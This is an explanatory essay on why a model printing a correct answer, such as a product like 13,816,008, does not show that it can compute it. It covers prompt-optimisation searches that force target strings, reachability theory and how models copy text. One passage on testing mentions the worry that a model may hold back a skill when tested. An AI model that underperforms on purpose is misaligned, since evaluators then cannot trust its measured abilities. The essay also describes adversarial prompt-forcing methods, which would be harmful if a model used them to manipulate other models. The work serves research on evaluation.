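# Why making a language model print a correct answer does not show that it can work the answer out

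## Two ways a model can come to print a correct answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text to follow it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a model prints a correct answer, it has often got there from the question by itself, but the prompt can also supply the answer, either openly or in a form that no reader would recognise. The printed text looks the same in both cases. A correct answer to a chemistry question therefore doesn't show that the model can do chemistry of that sort, though most readers would conclude that it can.

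### How a language model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical account of the field, describes the usual way of building that vocabulary. A program starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats. In the book's example, the text is "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede", so eight characters have become three tokens. On English text, common words mostly end up as one token each.

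Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic inside models, every whole number up to 999 is a single token in Meta's Llama, while in the older GPT-J this is guaranteed only up to 520. Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. An eight-digit number therefore takes at least three tokens in Llama and eight in Qwen, not counting commas.

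Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The program picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole string *s*, made of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, after a prompt *c* is the product of the step-by-step probabilities:

Pr(*s* | *c*) = Pr(*s*₁ | *c*) × Pr(*s*₂ | *c*, *s*₁) × … × Pr(*s*ₙ | *c*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

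Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that real text gets a high probability. This process uses no rules of arithmetic. As Baptista and colleagues remark, nothing prevents a model from printing that 2 × 2 = 5, though good training makes this unlikely.

There are two basic ways of picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

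The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can decide whether a model looks able to multiply. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers trained small models on multiplication problems, some with the steps of long multiplication and the rest with only question and answer. When a tenth or a quarter of the examples included steps, accuracy was close to zero under greedy decoding, but under sampling it jumped, in some runs, to roughly the share of examples with steps. The likely reason is that the most probable opening was a bare answer, which greedy decoding always chose, whereas sampling sometimes opened with the worked steps and got the product right.

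A task is also distinct from the single cases that make it up. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a task, and each of the 81 million ordered pairs of such numbers (9,000 × 9,000) is one input. An output is what the model prints for one input on one run. Baptista and colleagues make the same distinction in their account of evaluation. They score a model on one prompt, then average over a distribution of prompts, and the choice of distribution defines the class of problems. The claim that a model can multiply four-digit numbers is about all 81 million pairs, while one correct output covers one pair on one run.

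### One product, three prompts

The product 4,738 × 2,916 is 13,816,008. Here are three prompts after which a model might print it:

- **The bare question:** "What is 4,738 × 2,916?"
- **The copy prompt:** "Repeat: 13,816,008"
- **The optimised prompt:** a line of word fragments and stray punctuation that nobody can read, which a program found by searching for whatever makes the model print 13,816,008.

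The third prompt is hypothetical, but researchers have produced many like it for other target strings. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding and prints 13,816,008 after all three.

When the prompt is just the bare question, it contains the two factors but no part of the product, so the eight digits must come from somewhere else. The model may have calculated them. It may have seen this product in its training text, though that is unlikely for an arbitrary pair of four-digit numbers. Or it may have used a calculator, since commercial services often pass larger calculations to a tool, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?*.

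Small language models often get multiplication wrong without a calculator. Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 problems in the form "a × b =", using greedy decoding and a limit of ten new tokens. Nearly half of the problems were two-digit by two-digit, and the best model got 60.8% of the whole set right. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit problems right, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. They did not test four-digit by four-digit problems. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average, so a reader who checked only the size of the number would have accepted most of them. Large commercial models do better, but these results suggest that a correct eight-digit product is real evidence of ability when the model was given only the factors.

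The copy prompt, by contrast, contains the product but neither factor, and its writer had already done the multiplication. If the writer had mistyped the product as 13,816,018, a model that follows the instruction would have printed that number. The output shows that the model can copy eight digits, which is a different ability from multiplying.

The optimised prompt does not visibly contain the product, but the search program needed the product to find that prompt. The program's target was 13,816,008 from the first step, and it kept whichever prompts moved the model towards that string. As with the copy prompt, somebody had the answer before the model printed anything.

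So a model can print the same ten characters either by supplying the product itself or by repeating a product that the prompter supplied. Changing a factor shows the difference. If 2,916 becomes 2,917, the bare question needs one new digit, and the model must then find 13,820,746. For the copy prompt, the writer has to work out 13,820,746 first. The optimised prompt has no place for the new factor, so the search has to start again with a new target.

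### How prompt search works

These methods search for a prompt that makes the model print a fixed target string. They start with a candidate prompt and score it by the probability that the model prints the target when given that prompt, computed with the product formula above. They then alter the candidate, score the variants, keep the best, and repeat until the model prints the target or time runs out. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the alterations.

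An early example is *AutoPrompt* (2020), which adds a few "trigger" tokens to the prompt, starts them as blanks, and swaps them one by one. Trying every token in the vocabulary at every position would take too much computation, so the method uses the model's gradients to estimate how the probability of the wanted answer would change if one token replaced another. It then tests only the most promising swaps directly. This requires access to the model's internals.

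Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used a descendant of this method to make chat models print chosen sentences. Their search began with a prompt of twenty exclamation marks and ran for 1,000 rounds. In each round it used gradients to shortlist replacements, ran the model on 256 candidates, and kept the one that made the target most probable. When the targets were opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, the search succeeded for 66% of them on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and for 40% on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Across all their targets, it succeeded on Vicuna for 91% of those up to ten tokens long, but for less than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens. On Llama the figures were 71% and less than 10%. By length alone, 13,816,008 would be among the easier targets.

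The prompts are gibberish, though not quite random. One that makes Llama print "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States" contains "wiki", "Road in" and "Minnesota" among brackets and other fragments. Another, which yields "Pet of the Day: September 27, 2017", contains "Pet of", "DAY2", and a run of letters that begins with "Sept" and has "sieben", the German for seven, in the middle. The "sieben" may be an accident, but pieces of the target seem to have ended up in the prompts without anybody putting them there. The prompts are also brittle. When Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token, the success rate fell below 20%.

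Sometimes the search finds a prompt that simply tells the model to copy the answer. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one model to write prompts that would make another print a given string, and rewarded it according to the probability the second model gave that string. In some runs it learned to write mostly "repeat after me" followed by the target, which solves the problem as they had set it. To get more varied prompts, they had to penalise the strategies found in earlier rounds.

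An unreadable prompt may be a garbled version of a readable one rather than a disguised copy prompt. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect as a readable one across the range of continuations the readable one produces. Their garbled version of "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website" contains "books", "gateway" and "URL". A search for a prompt that produces 13,816,008 could in principle find a garbled version of the multiplication question, and the model might then really be multiplying. Neither the prompt's text nor the score, which measures only how probable the string is, would show whether this has happened.

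### A definition that every string satisfies

Researchers ran into this problem early, while working on something else. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, wanted to find out how much of its training text GPT-2, a model from OpenAI, could reproduce word for word. For that they needed to define what it is for a model to "know" a string. They called a string *s* extractable if some prefix *c* exists (a prefix is what the other sections call a prompt) such that *s* is the most probable continuation of its length:

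*s* = arg max Pr(*s′* | *c*), over all strings *s′* as long as *s*

Researchers can't search all strings unless the strings are very short, so in practice they use greedy decoding or a similar procedure instead of finding the exact maximum.

The definition's weak point is that it requires only that some prefix exists, and puts no condition on what the prefix contains. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that many models will correctly follow the instruction "Repeat the following sentence", which makes any string count as known. They also dismissed repairs such as ruling out prefixes that contain the string, because one can ask a model to put a sentence into lower case. If you give it the sentence in capitals, the prefix no longer contains the exact string, yet the model needs to know no more than before.

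Changing case cannot disguise a number written in digits, but other disguises are easy to find. The prompt "Write in figures: thirteen million, eight hundred and sixteen thousand and eight" does not contain 13,816,008, and neither does a prompt that spells the number backwards and asks for the reverse. A rule against one of these disguises would still allow the others, and it is hard to see where the list of rules would end.

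Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by prompting their models only with short prefixes. That was reasonable for their purpose, since a long passage of training text does not fit into a few words of prompt. Their main finding does not depend on the loophole. Over 600 of the 1,800 candidate passages they had GPT-2 generate were verbatim training text, and nobody had supplied those passages in the prompts. Limiting the prompt's length does not help with a short answer, though, because even a prompt as short as "Repeat: 13,816,008" can contain it.

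### What people infer from an output

People draw conclusions about a model's abilities from both its correct and its incorrect answers, and a correct answer can mislead them. Baptista and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model whether a man who drives from New York to Philadelphia on Monday and back along the same route on Tuesday, between the same hours, must pass some point at the same time on both days. The model correctly printed "Yes", which they note a casual user might take for logical reasoning. When asked to explain its answer, it produced an argument with mathematical errors, one of which put the man in the same place at the end of both days. Nobody had supplied the answer, but a yes-or-no question leaves a lot of room for luck, unlike a question whose answer is an eight-digit product.

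Failures can also mislead. The same model gave 473 × 45 as 21,385, one digit off, but gave the correct 21,285 when the prompt included extra text to guide it. Anyone who saw only the first attempt would have concluded too soon that the model couldn't do this multiplication.

Even text with no bearing on the task can change a model's scores. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions about tone, persona or ritual that had this effect, without using the model's internals. Another model wrote 24 candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the five that scored best on sample questions and had them rewritten into 24 new ones, repeating this for three rounds. The largest model they tried, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with the winning instructions, against 59.8% with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step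 reasoning. The smallest model showed no gain. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead, the search found irrelevant-looking instructions that made models choose wrong answers, usually more reliably than a plain order to pick the most incorrect one.

A wrong answer can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, that this prompt failed to bring it out, or, as some people who test models for safety worry, that the model has the skill and does not use it when asked. Because of the last possibility, a tester may keep trying prompts until the right answer appears, then conclude that the model had been holding it back. But if the search for a prompt began from the answer, the model may only be repeating what the search put into the prompt.

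## Which strings a prompt can make a model print

Whether the right prompt can make a model print almost any string depends on how long the prompt may be. With no length limit, the prompt can contain the string, and a model that copies well will print it. If the prompt must be much shorter than the string, nearly all strings have no prompt that works, because there are far fewer short prompts than long strings.

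### The reachable set

Greedy decoding gives the simplest definition, because each prompt then has exactly one output. Write *G*(*c*) for what the model prints after the prompt *c*, cut to the length of the string in question. A string *s* is reachable if *G*(*c*) = *s* for at least one prompt *c*, and the reachable set contains all such strings. With a limit of *k* tokens on the prompt, the set is:

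*R*ₖ = { *s* : *G*(*c*) = *s* for some prompt *c* of at most *k* tokens }

Raising *k* can add strings to the set but never removes any. The string 13,816,008 is in the set once *k* is large enough to allow the prompt "Repeat: 13,816,008", assuming the model follows the instruction. The false product 13,816,018 gets in the same way.

The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, into a desired state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models. Under its definition, a string is reachable from a given text if adding some tokens in front of that text makes the model print the string next. The definition excludes, as trivial, the case where the prompter types the target into the place where the model's output should go. It does not exclude the copy prompt, because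 the model still produces the digits after "Repeat: 13,816,008". It therefore has the same loophole that Carlini and colleagues conceded in their definition of extractable text.

Bhargava and colleagues call a model "output controllable" if every string is reachable from every starting text. Nobody could check that by experiment, so they also define a weaker property that researchers can estimate. It uses a set of test cases, each pairing a starting text with a target string. A model is *k*-ε controllable on that set if prompts of at most *k* tokens can reach the target in at least a share 1 − ε of the cases. With *k* = 10 and ε = 0.03, for example, prompts of at most ten tokens can reach the target in at least 97% of the cases.

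### How probable the string has to be

When a model samples its tokens, one prompt can lead to many strings, so we have to decide how probable a string must be to count as reachable. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines the θ-reachable set as the sentences that the model produces with probability θ or more.

Which strings count as reachable depends on the threshold θ. If any probability above zero is enough, every string is reachable after every prompt, since a language model gives each token in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability. If θ is above one half, a reachable string must also be the greedy output, because a product of token probabilities can exceed one half only if every factor does. But a greedy output can have a probability far below one half. For example, if each token in a 100-token string has probability 0.9 given the ones before it, greedy decoding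 prints the string every time, but sampling prints it only about once in 38,000 runs (0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027).

How long the model may run also matters. Soatto and colleagues start with a user who chooses only the first token and then lets the model run by itself. Given enough time, a sampling model would produce almost everything, a result they concede is not very interesting. They then limit the time, for example to a prompt engineer's working day, and let the user write more of the text. Bhargava and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the target to come immediately after the prompt and the starting text.

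Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so Soatto and colleagues consider only what they call meaningful sentences. These are the sentences that can be built by cutting up, joining and completing stretches of text found on the internet. They need not be true or sensible, as long as somebody could have written and posted them. Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model produce it with probability close to one.

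The paper concludes that well-trained models are controllable in this sense, but the conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It defines a well-trained model as one whose output is meaningful whenever the model prints it with at least a certain probability. This doesn't imply that the model can print every meaningful sentence. The paper assumes that separately, as a postulate about how a well-trained model behaves. The definitions are useful, but the paper isn't evidence that any actual model can print any given sentence.

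### What a search has reached

You can prove that a string is reachable by finding one prompt that makes the model print it, but to prove that it is unreachable you have to rule out every prompt. With the 65,536-token vocabulary of the Falcon models, there are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues therefore measured what a search for prompts could find on three open models from 2023: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

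The starting texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and every target was a single token. For prompts of one to three tokens, the program tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then repeated the process to add another token in front of it. If that failed, it ran a gradient-based search, like the one Cherepanova and Zou used, for prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens. Each of these searches had 34 rounds, compared with Cherepanova and Zou's 1,000.

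They chose the targets in three ways. The first was the token that really came next in the article. For the second they took the 75 tokens that the model itself rated likeliest to come next, and for the third they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. The shares reached with at most ten prompt tokens were:

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
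| One of the 75 likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Random token | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is based on 5,000 cases for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b, and the random-token figure is based on 616 cases. The first row, which people tend to quote, is the least surprising, because the true next token is often the one the model would have picked, or nearly picked, without any prompt.

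The second row matters more for using reachability as evidence. Suppose the starting text is "The Titanic sank in the year". Only one continuation gives the right year, so most of the 75 likeliest next tokens would lead to a wrong or irrelevant answer. Yet a search of this kind reached between 85% and 89% of the 75 likeliest tokens. If the search finds a prompt that makes the model print 1912, that is little evidence that the model knows the date, because the same search would probably have found a prompt for 1913 too.

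Bhargava and colleagues write that over half of the random-token targets were unreachable, but the experiment shows only that, in 34 rounds, their search found no prompt of at most ten tokens that produced them. They say that such results give a lower bound on the reachable set. A longer search might have reached many more targets, but we can't tell from these data how many.

Among the random tokens that the search reached, the model's original ranking of a token was almost unrelated to how long the prompt had to be. Some of the tokens that the model had ranked least likely became its first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

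These results cover only targets of one token. Bhargava and colleagues left longer targets to later work, and the results can't be assumed to extend to them, because a prompt that forces the first token of a sentence also has to force every later one. Cherepanova and Zou's success rates fell steeply as their targets grew longer, which suggests that this quickly gets harder.

### Prompts made of numbers instead of words

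A model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A prompter with access to the model's internals can choose these vectors directly. The result, called a soft prompt, allows far more freedom than a word prompt, because a vocabulary has only some tens of thousands of vectors, while a soft prompt can use any numbers.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether this freedom is enough to produce every possible output. A function is surjective if every element of its output space is the result of at least one input. On the real numbers, doubling is surjective because every number is twice its half, but squaring isn't because no real number has a square of −1.

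Their main theorem concerns a design that GPT-style models use in every layer, pre-layer normalisation. Before a layer does its calculation, it rescales the incoming vector *x* to a standard size, an operation written LN(*x*). It then does its calculation *f* on the rescaled vector and adds the result to the original *x*:

*g*(*x*) = *x* + *f*(LN(*x*))

The size of the rescaled vector stays within a fixed range, so *f* can change *x* by only a limited amount, however large *x* is. Surjectivity follows from this limit. A simpler example shows why, with a single number in place of the vector and 3 sin *x*, which stays between −3 and 3, in place of the calculation. The function *g*(*x*) = *x* + 3 sin *x* is at most 100 at *x* = 97 and at least 100 at *x* = 103. Since *g* has no jumps, it must equal 100 somewhere in between. The same reasoning works for any other number.

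The proof for vectors uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. For a desired output *y*, Jiang and Haghtalab define *F*(*x*) = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). Because *f*(LN(*x*)) is bounded, *F* maps a large enough ball into itself, so some point *x*\* satisfies *x*\* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*\*)). Rearranging gives *g*(*x*\*) = *y*. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends from one layer to the whole stack.

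The proof requires only that *f* be continuous, so it also holds for an untrained model with random weights, which can't multiply or do other useful tasks. Jiang and Haghtalab make a similar point with the identity function, which is surjective but isn't capable, since it only returns its input unchanged.

Attention without this wrapping can fail to be surjective, which means that some outputs cannot be produced by any input. Attention updates the vector at one position with information from earlier positions. The result is usually a weighted average, with weights that come from a formula called softmax and always add up to one. For some settings of the model's parameters, the weight that a position gives to its own vector shrinks so fast as the vector grows that a larger input no longer produces a larger output. If the first output is small, the second must then also stay within limits,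 so no input gives a small first output and a very large second one. Jiang and Haghtalab show that such settings make up a region of non-zero volume, so they aren't isolated exceptions, although attention may still be surjective for other settings.

Bhargava and colleagues had earlier proved a limit on attention that applies when part of the text is fixed. They split the output of one attention layer into a part that comes from the fixed text and a part that comes from the prompter's *k* vectors, whose size they cap. If the fixed part points too far away from the desired output, the prompter's part is too small to correct it, and the output is unreachable. The amount the prompter can correct grows in proportion to *k*. This doesn't contradict the surjectivity theorem, which applies when the prompter can choose every input vector and make it as large as necessary. The limit covers only one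 layer, so it doesn't determine which words a complete model can print.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their theorem on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, published long after the model was trained, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. Their program adjusted the first input vector until the model's first output token matched the first token of the target string, then did the same for each later token. It reproduced all 45 strings, including a 37-word news sentence, at about ten seconds per token. Jiang and Haghtalab warn that this matters in copyright disputes, where people may treat a reproduced sentence as a sign that the model trained on it.

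The experiment gave the prompter one freely chosen vector for every token of output. This is much more favourable to the prompter than ordinary use, in which the model's later inputs are the tokens it has just printed. Jiang and Haghtalab also proved that surjectivity fails when a model has to feed its first output vector back in to produce the second. Each layer can move a vector only a limited distance, so the second output always lies within a fixed distance of the first. This result does not show that any particular pair of words is impossible to print, though, because many different vectors lead to the same token.

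The theorem proves only that an input producing a given final vector exists. That input may be too hard to compute, and it may have to be so large or unusual that it resembles nothing a user would type. It also need not correspond to any sequence of words. But the theorem does mean that training alone cannot make any final vector impossible to produce for somebody who controls the input vectors.

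### The counting limit

For prompts made of words, there is a limit that depends on neither the model nor the search method. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000ⁿ strings of *n* tokens, and almost exactly 50,000ᵏ prompts of at most *k* tokens, since the prompts shorter than *k* add only about one part in 50,000. Under greedy decoding each prompt leads to one string. Prompts of at most *k* tokens can therefore reach at most this share of the strings of *n* tokens:

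50,000ᵏ / 50,000ⁿ = 50,000ᵏ⁻ⁿ

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of up to 50 tokens can make a model print at most a fraction of about 50,000⁻⁵⁰, or one in 10²³⁵, of all 100-token strings. Even if the prompt is only one token shorter than the string, at least 99.99% of the strings are still out of reach. More training or searching can't change this, because there are too few prompts.

Once the prompt may be as long as the string, counting prompts no longer rules out any string. A prompt that contains the string and an instruction such as "Repeat:" is only a few tokens longer than the string. The claim that a prompt can make a model print "almost any string" is therefore true only if the prompt may be about as long as the string.

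Sampling hardly changes this. After any one prompt, at most 1/θ strings can have a probability of θ or more, because the probabilities add up to one. If a string counts as reachable when it has at least a 1% chance, each prompt reaches at most 100 strings, and the share of strings that are reachable rises from one in 10²³⁵ to at most one in 10²³³.

In theory, soft prompts escape the limit. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, and picking out one token from 50,000 takes just under 16 bits, so a single vector could encode about 4,200 tokens of text. The GPT-2 experiment didn't test this, since it used as many vectors as there were tokens to print. How much text a model can actually produce from one vector has to be found by experiment.

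The unreachable strings are nearly all gibberish that nobody would ask for, which limits what the count can show. Soatto and colleagues estimate that 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ or more sequences would fill a model's context, the longest text it can take in, though their own round figures, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 positions, give 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. The sentences that people might write are a vanishingly small part of either number. There are about 10²³⁵ prompts of 50 tokens, so counting cannot rule out that such prompts reach every 100-token passage anybody will ever want. Whether they do depends on the model and on the search. Cherepanova and Zou's success rate dropped when the targets reached about the length of their prompts, but those targets were ordinary sentences, so a harder search is a likelier cause than a shortage of prompts.

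There are enough short prompts to give each short answer its own. For example, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts and only 90 million eight-digit numbers. For the single-token targets of Bhargava and colleagues, one prompt token would have been enough in principle. A cap on prompt length is therefore a real restriction only when the target is long, such as a page of text.

### Different routes to the same words

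A model needs less help from the prompt to print a familiar string than a random one. Li and colleagues give the example "over the lazy dog", which the model is likely to print after either "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" or "The quick brown fox jumps". The first prompt contains the words, while the second contains none of them and the model completes a sentence that appears often in its training text. Both prompts score well on the measure that the search maximises.

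Apart from a few lucky exceptions, a prompt can make a model print a string of random words only by something like the first route. Without the right prompt, the model is no more likely to print that string than billions of others, so, as the counting limit implies, the prompt has to single it out, either by spelling out the words or by encoding them.

Li and colleagues mostly tested strings that at least one ordinary prompt was sure to produce. They took 64-token passages from a large collection of web pages, had Llama-3.1 8B continue them with greedy decoding, and used 4,096 of the continuations as targets. Although these ordinary prompts existed, the version of their prompt-writing model that relied on repetition had the highest average score of the single versions they tried. Later versions wrote other kinds of prompts, such as ones that started with a heading or some context. For the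 words "most inexhaustible source of magic", one such prompt was "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our".

Prompting methods also differ in how much the prompter must know in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab contrast "repeat after me" prompts, which teach the prompter nothing new, with attacks that force only a stock opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", and leave the model to continue. Any information after that opening comes from the model. If someone searches for a prompt that makes the model print "The product of 4,738 and 2,916 is" and the model then adds 13,816,008, the target did not include those eight digits.

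The garbled prompts that act like readable ones convey a request instead of an answer. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), which predates *Demystifying optimized prompts*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues measured how closely such a prompt can match a readable one. They had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to a readable prompt, then searched for another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. They compared the two prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses and grows as the distributions move apart.

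One of the readable prompts was "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." The search turned it into a line that contains "problem", "caused", "To use" and "AI" among scraps of Russian and other languages. This line's divergence from the original was 4.3. For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the 100 responses and asked to guess the prompt. Its guess, a sensible question about issues that the use of AI might cause, had a divergence of 14.0. Over 100 prompts, the search came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

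Many of these garbled prompts also worked on models that were not used in the search. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 prompts found on Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original request. Google's Gemini Pro got the top mark on 75 of them, GPT-4 on 62 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Prompts that worked only because of quirks in Vicuna's parameters would be unlikely to work on other models this often, so part of the request must survive in the garbled text, perhaps in the readable fragments left from GPT-4's guess.

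These prompts had to account for 100 different responses to the same request, and a prompt that merely contained one response would have scored badly on the other 99. A search for a prompt that produces a single string does not penalize prompts that merely contain that string.

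## How models copy text, and why copying is a skill of its own

A prompt that contains its target output can get a language model to print that output because language models are good at copying. Researchers have found some of the parts of a model that copy text, and those parts copy a false product as easily as a true one. Copying sometimes fails, often in models that are strong at mathematics.

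### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head takes its own weighted average over the positions so far.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how two heads in different layers can work together to copy a sequence. Suppose a model is copying a false product from the prompt "Repeat: 13,816,018" and splits the number into the tokens "13", ",", "816", "," and "018". It has just printed "13" and needs the next token.

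1. A head in an earlier layer has added to each position a record of the token before it. The position of the first comma in the prompt therefore records that "13" came just before.
2. The second head, the induction head, gives most weight to positions whose record matches the current token, "13". This leads it to that first comma.
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token at that position, and the model prints a comma.

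The next step is harder because two tokens in the prompt, "816" and "018", come after a comma. The model has to match "13," instead of the comma alone. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head allows matches on several recent tokens.

Induction heads follow a general rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely the next time A appears. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences of random tokens. Even models with only two layers of attention can have these heads. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models and showed that the models depend on them, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

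### Copying by token and copying by meaning

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested larger models, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found a second kind of copying head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads attend to the last token of a word that spans several tokens and pass on the whole word.

To find these heads, they ran a model on a prompt that contained a repeated sequence and recorded the output of one head. They inserted that output into a run on a second prompt, in which other tokens replaced the first copy of the sequence. If this made the next random token more probable, the head was copying tokens. If it made the second token of an upcoming word more probable, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word.

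They then switched off the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their output with its average over 1,024 random documents. The test prompts gave a numbered list of ten items and began a second list, which the model had to complete with the same items, their translations, or their synonyms or antonyms. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Token heads off | Concept heads off |
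|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | unaffected | accuracy falls |

Models can still copy English words after either treatment because they can copy them by either route. When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token heads among the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b and had the model copy a literary sentence, it paraphrased the sentence, dropping "not without pleasure" and changing "in many cases" to "many times". After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form instead of copying it.

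The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in two of the four models. In OLMo-2-7b, switching off concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens, and in Pythia-6.9b, switching off token heads also made it worse at translating. Pythia was trained on far less text than the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may be partly fused.

They did not test long numbers, but an arbitrary eight-digit number is much like a string of random tokens, because a paraphrase of it would be a different number. Copying it exactly probably depends on the token route, which works the same way for 13,816,018 as for 13,816,008, whether or not the model can multiply.

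### Where copying breaks down

The longer the string, the more chances a model has to make a mistake in copying it. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tested models on copying data into program code, gives a formula for this. If a model copies each item correctly with probability *q*, and errors are independent, it copies *N* items perfectly with probability *q*ᴺ. With *q* = 0.999, a model copies eight digits perfectly 99.2% of the time, but it copies a list of 1,000 items perfectly only 37% of the time.

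Repetition often affects copying more than length does. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copy random strings of letters almost flawlessly, but often go wrong on long runs of a single letter. They record three attempts by Qwen3.5 models to copy 300 identical letters. One output was too long, one stopped early and one was empty.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of only two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. They built many of these strings to contain repeated parts. All three models failed to copy a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. They also repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped some tokens at random. The models copied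 worse when more of the repetition was left intact.

Wen and colleagues start their explanation with the ambiguous comma. A model that finds its place by matching recent text gets lost when the same text occurs in many places. It could instead track its position and fetch, say, the 412th symbol, but that is harder for a transformer to learn because the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string. The researchers trained small transformers on the task and found signs of both methods in the models' attention patterns. This supports their view that larger models also mix the two, but it doesn't prove it.

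Stopping in the right place is also hard, because the recent text looks the same after 299 copies of "b" as after 300. Guo and colleagues proved that for some transformer designs, once a run is long enough, adding another identical letter doesn't change the next-token probabilities at all, so these models can't copy such a run and stop in the right place. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the method most current models use to represent position, but small models that Guo and colleagues trained with RoPE had similar trouble. On strings of about 2,000 letters, those models copied 97% of random strings perfectly but only 26% of single-letter strings, with large differences between training runs.

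The cause of a particular failure may still be unclear. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models copy repeated items into a call to an outside tool. The models copied perfectly up to a certain length, and then their accuracy collapsed. The paper notes that the test can't show whether a model misread the input, lost its place or failed to decide when to stop.

When a user asks a model to repeat one word many times, it may drift into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to attention sinks, the tendency of models to give unusually large weight to the first token of a text. Long repetitions disrupt the circuit that produces this effect. A targeted patch fixed the problem without hurting the model's overall performance, which suggests the fault is local rather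 than general.

Models can also make mistakes when copying ordinary text. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tested three leading commercial models on exact copying of contracts, literature, code and random sequences, and even the strongest fell well short of perfect.

A few tokens cause errors even in very short strings. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes these "glitch tokens" as anomalous tokens that can trigger unexpected and often wrong behaviour. One known cause is that a token appears so rarely in the training text that the model hardly learns to use it. Feucht and colleagues avoided such cases by drawing their random tokens from shuffled real documents. One proposed repair, *GlitchPatch* (2026), splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model. If a model can't repeat a glitch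 token, the problem is probably limited to that token, and the model may copy everything else well.

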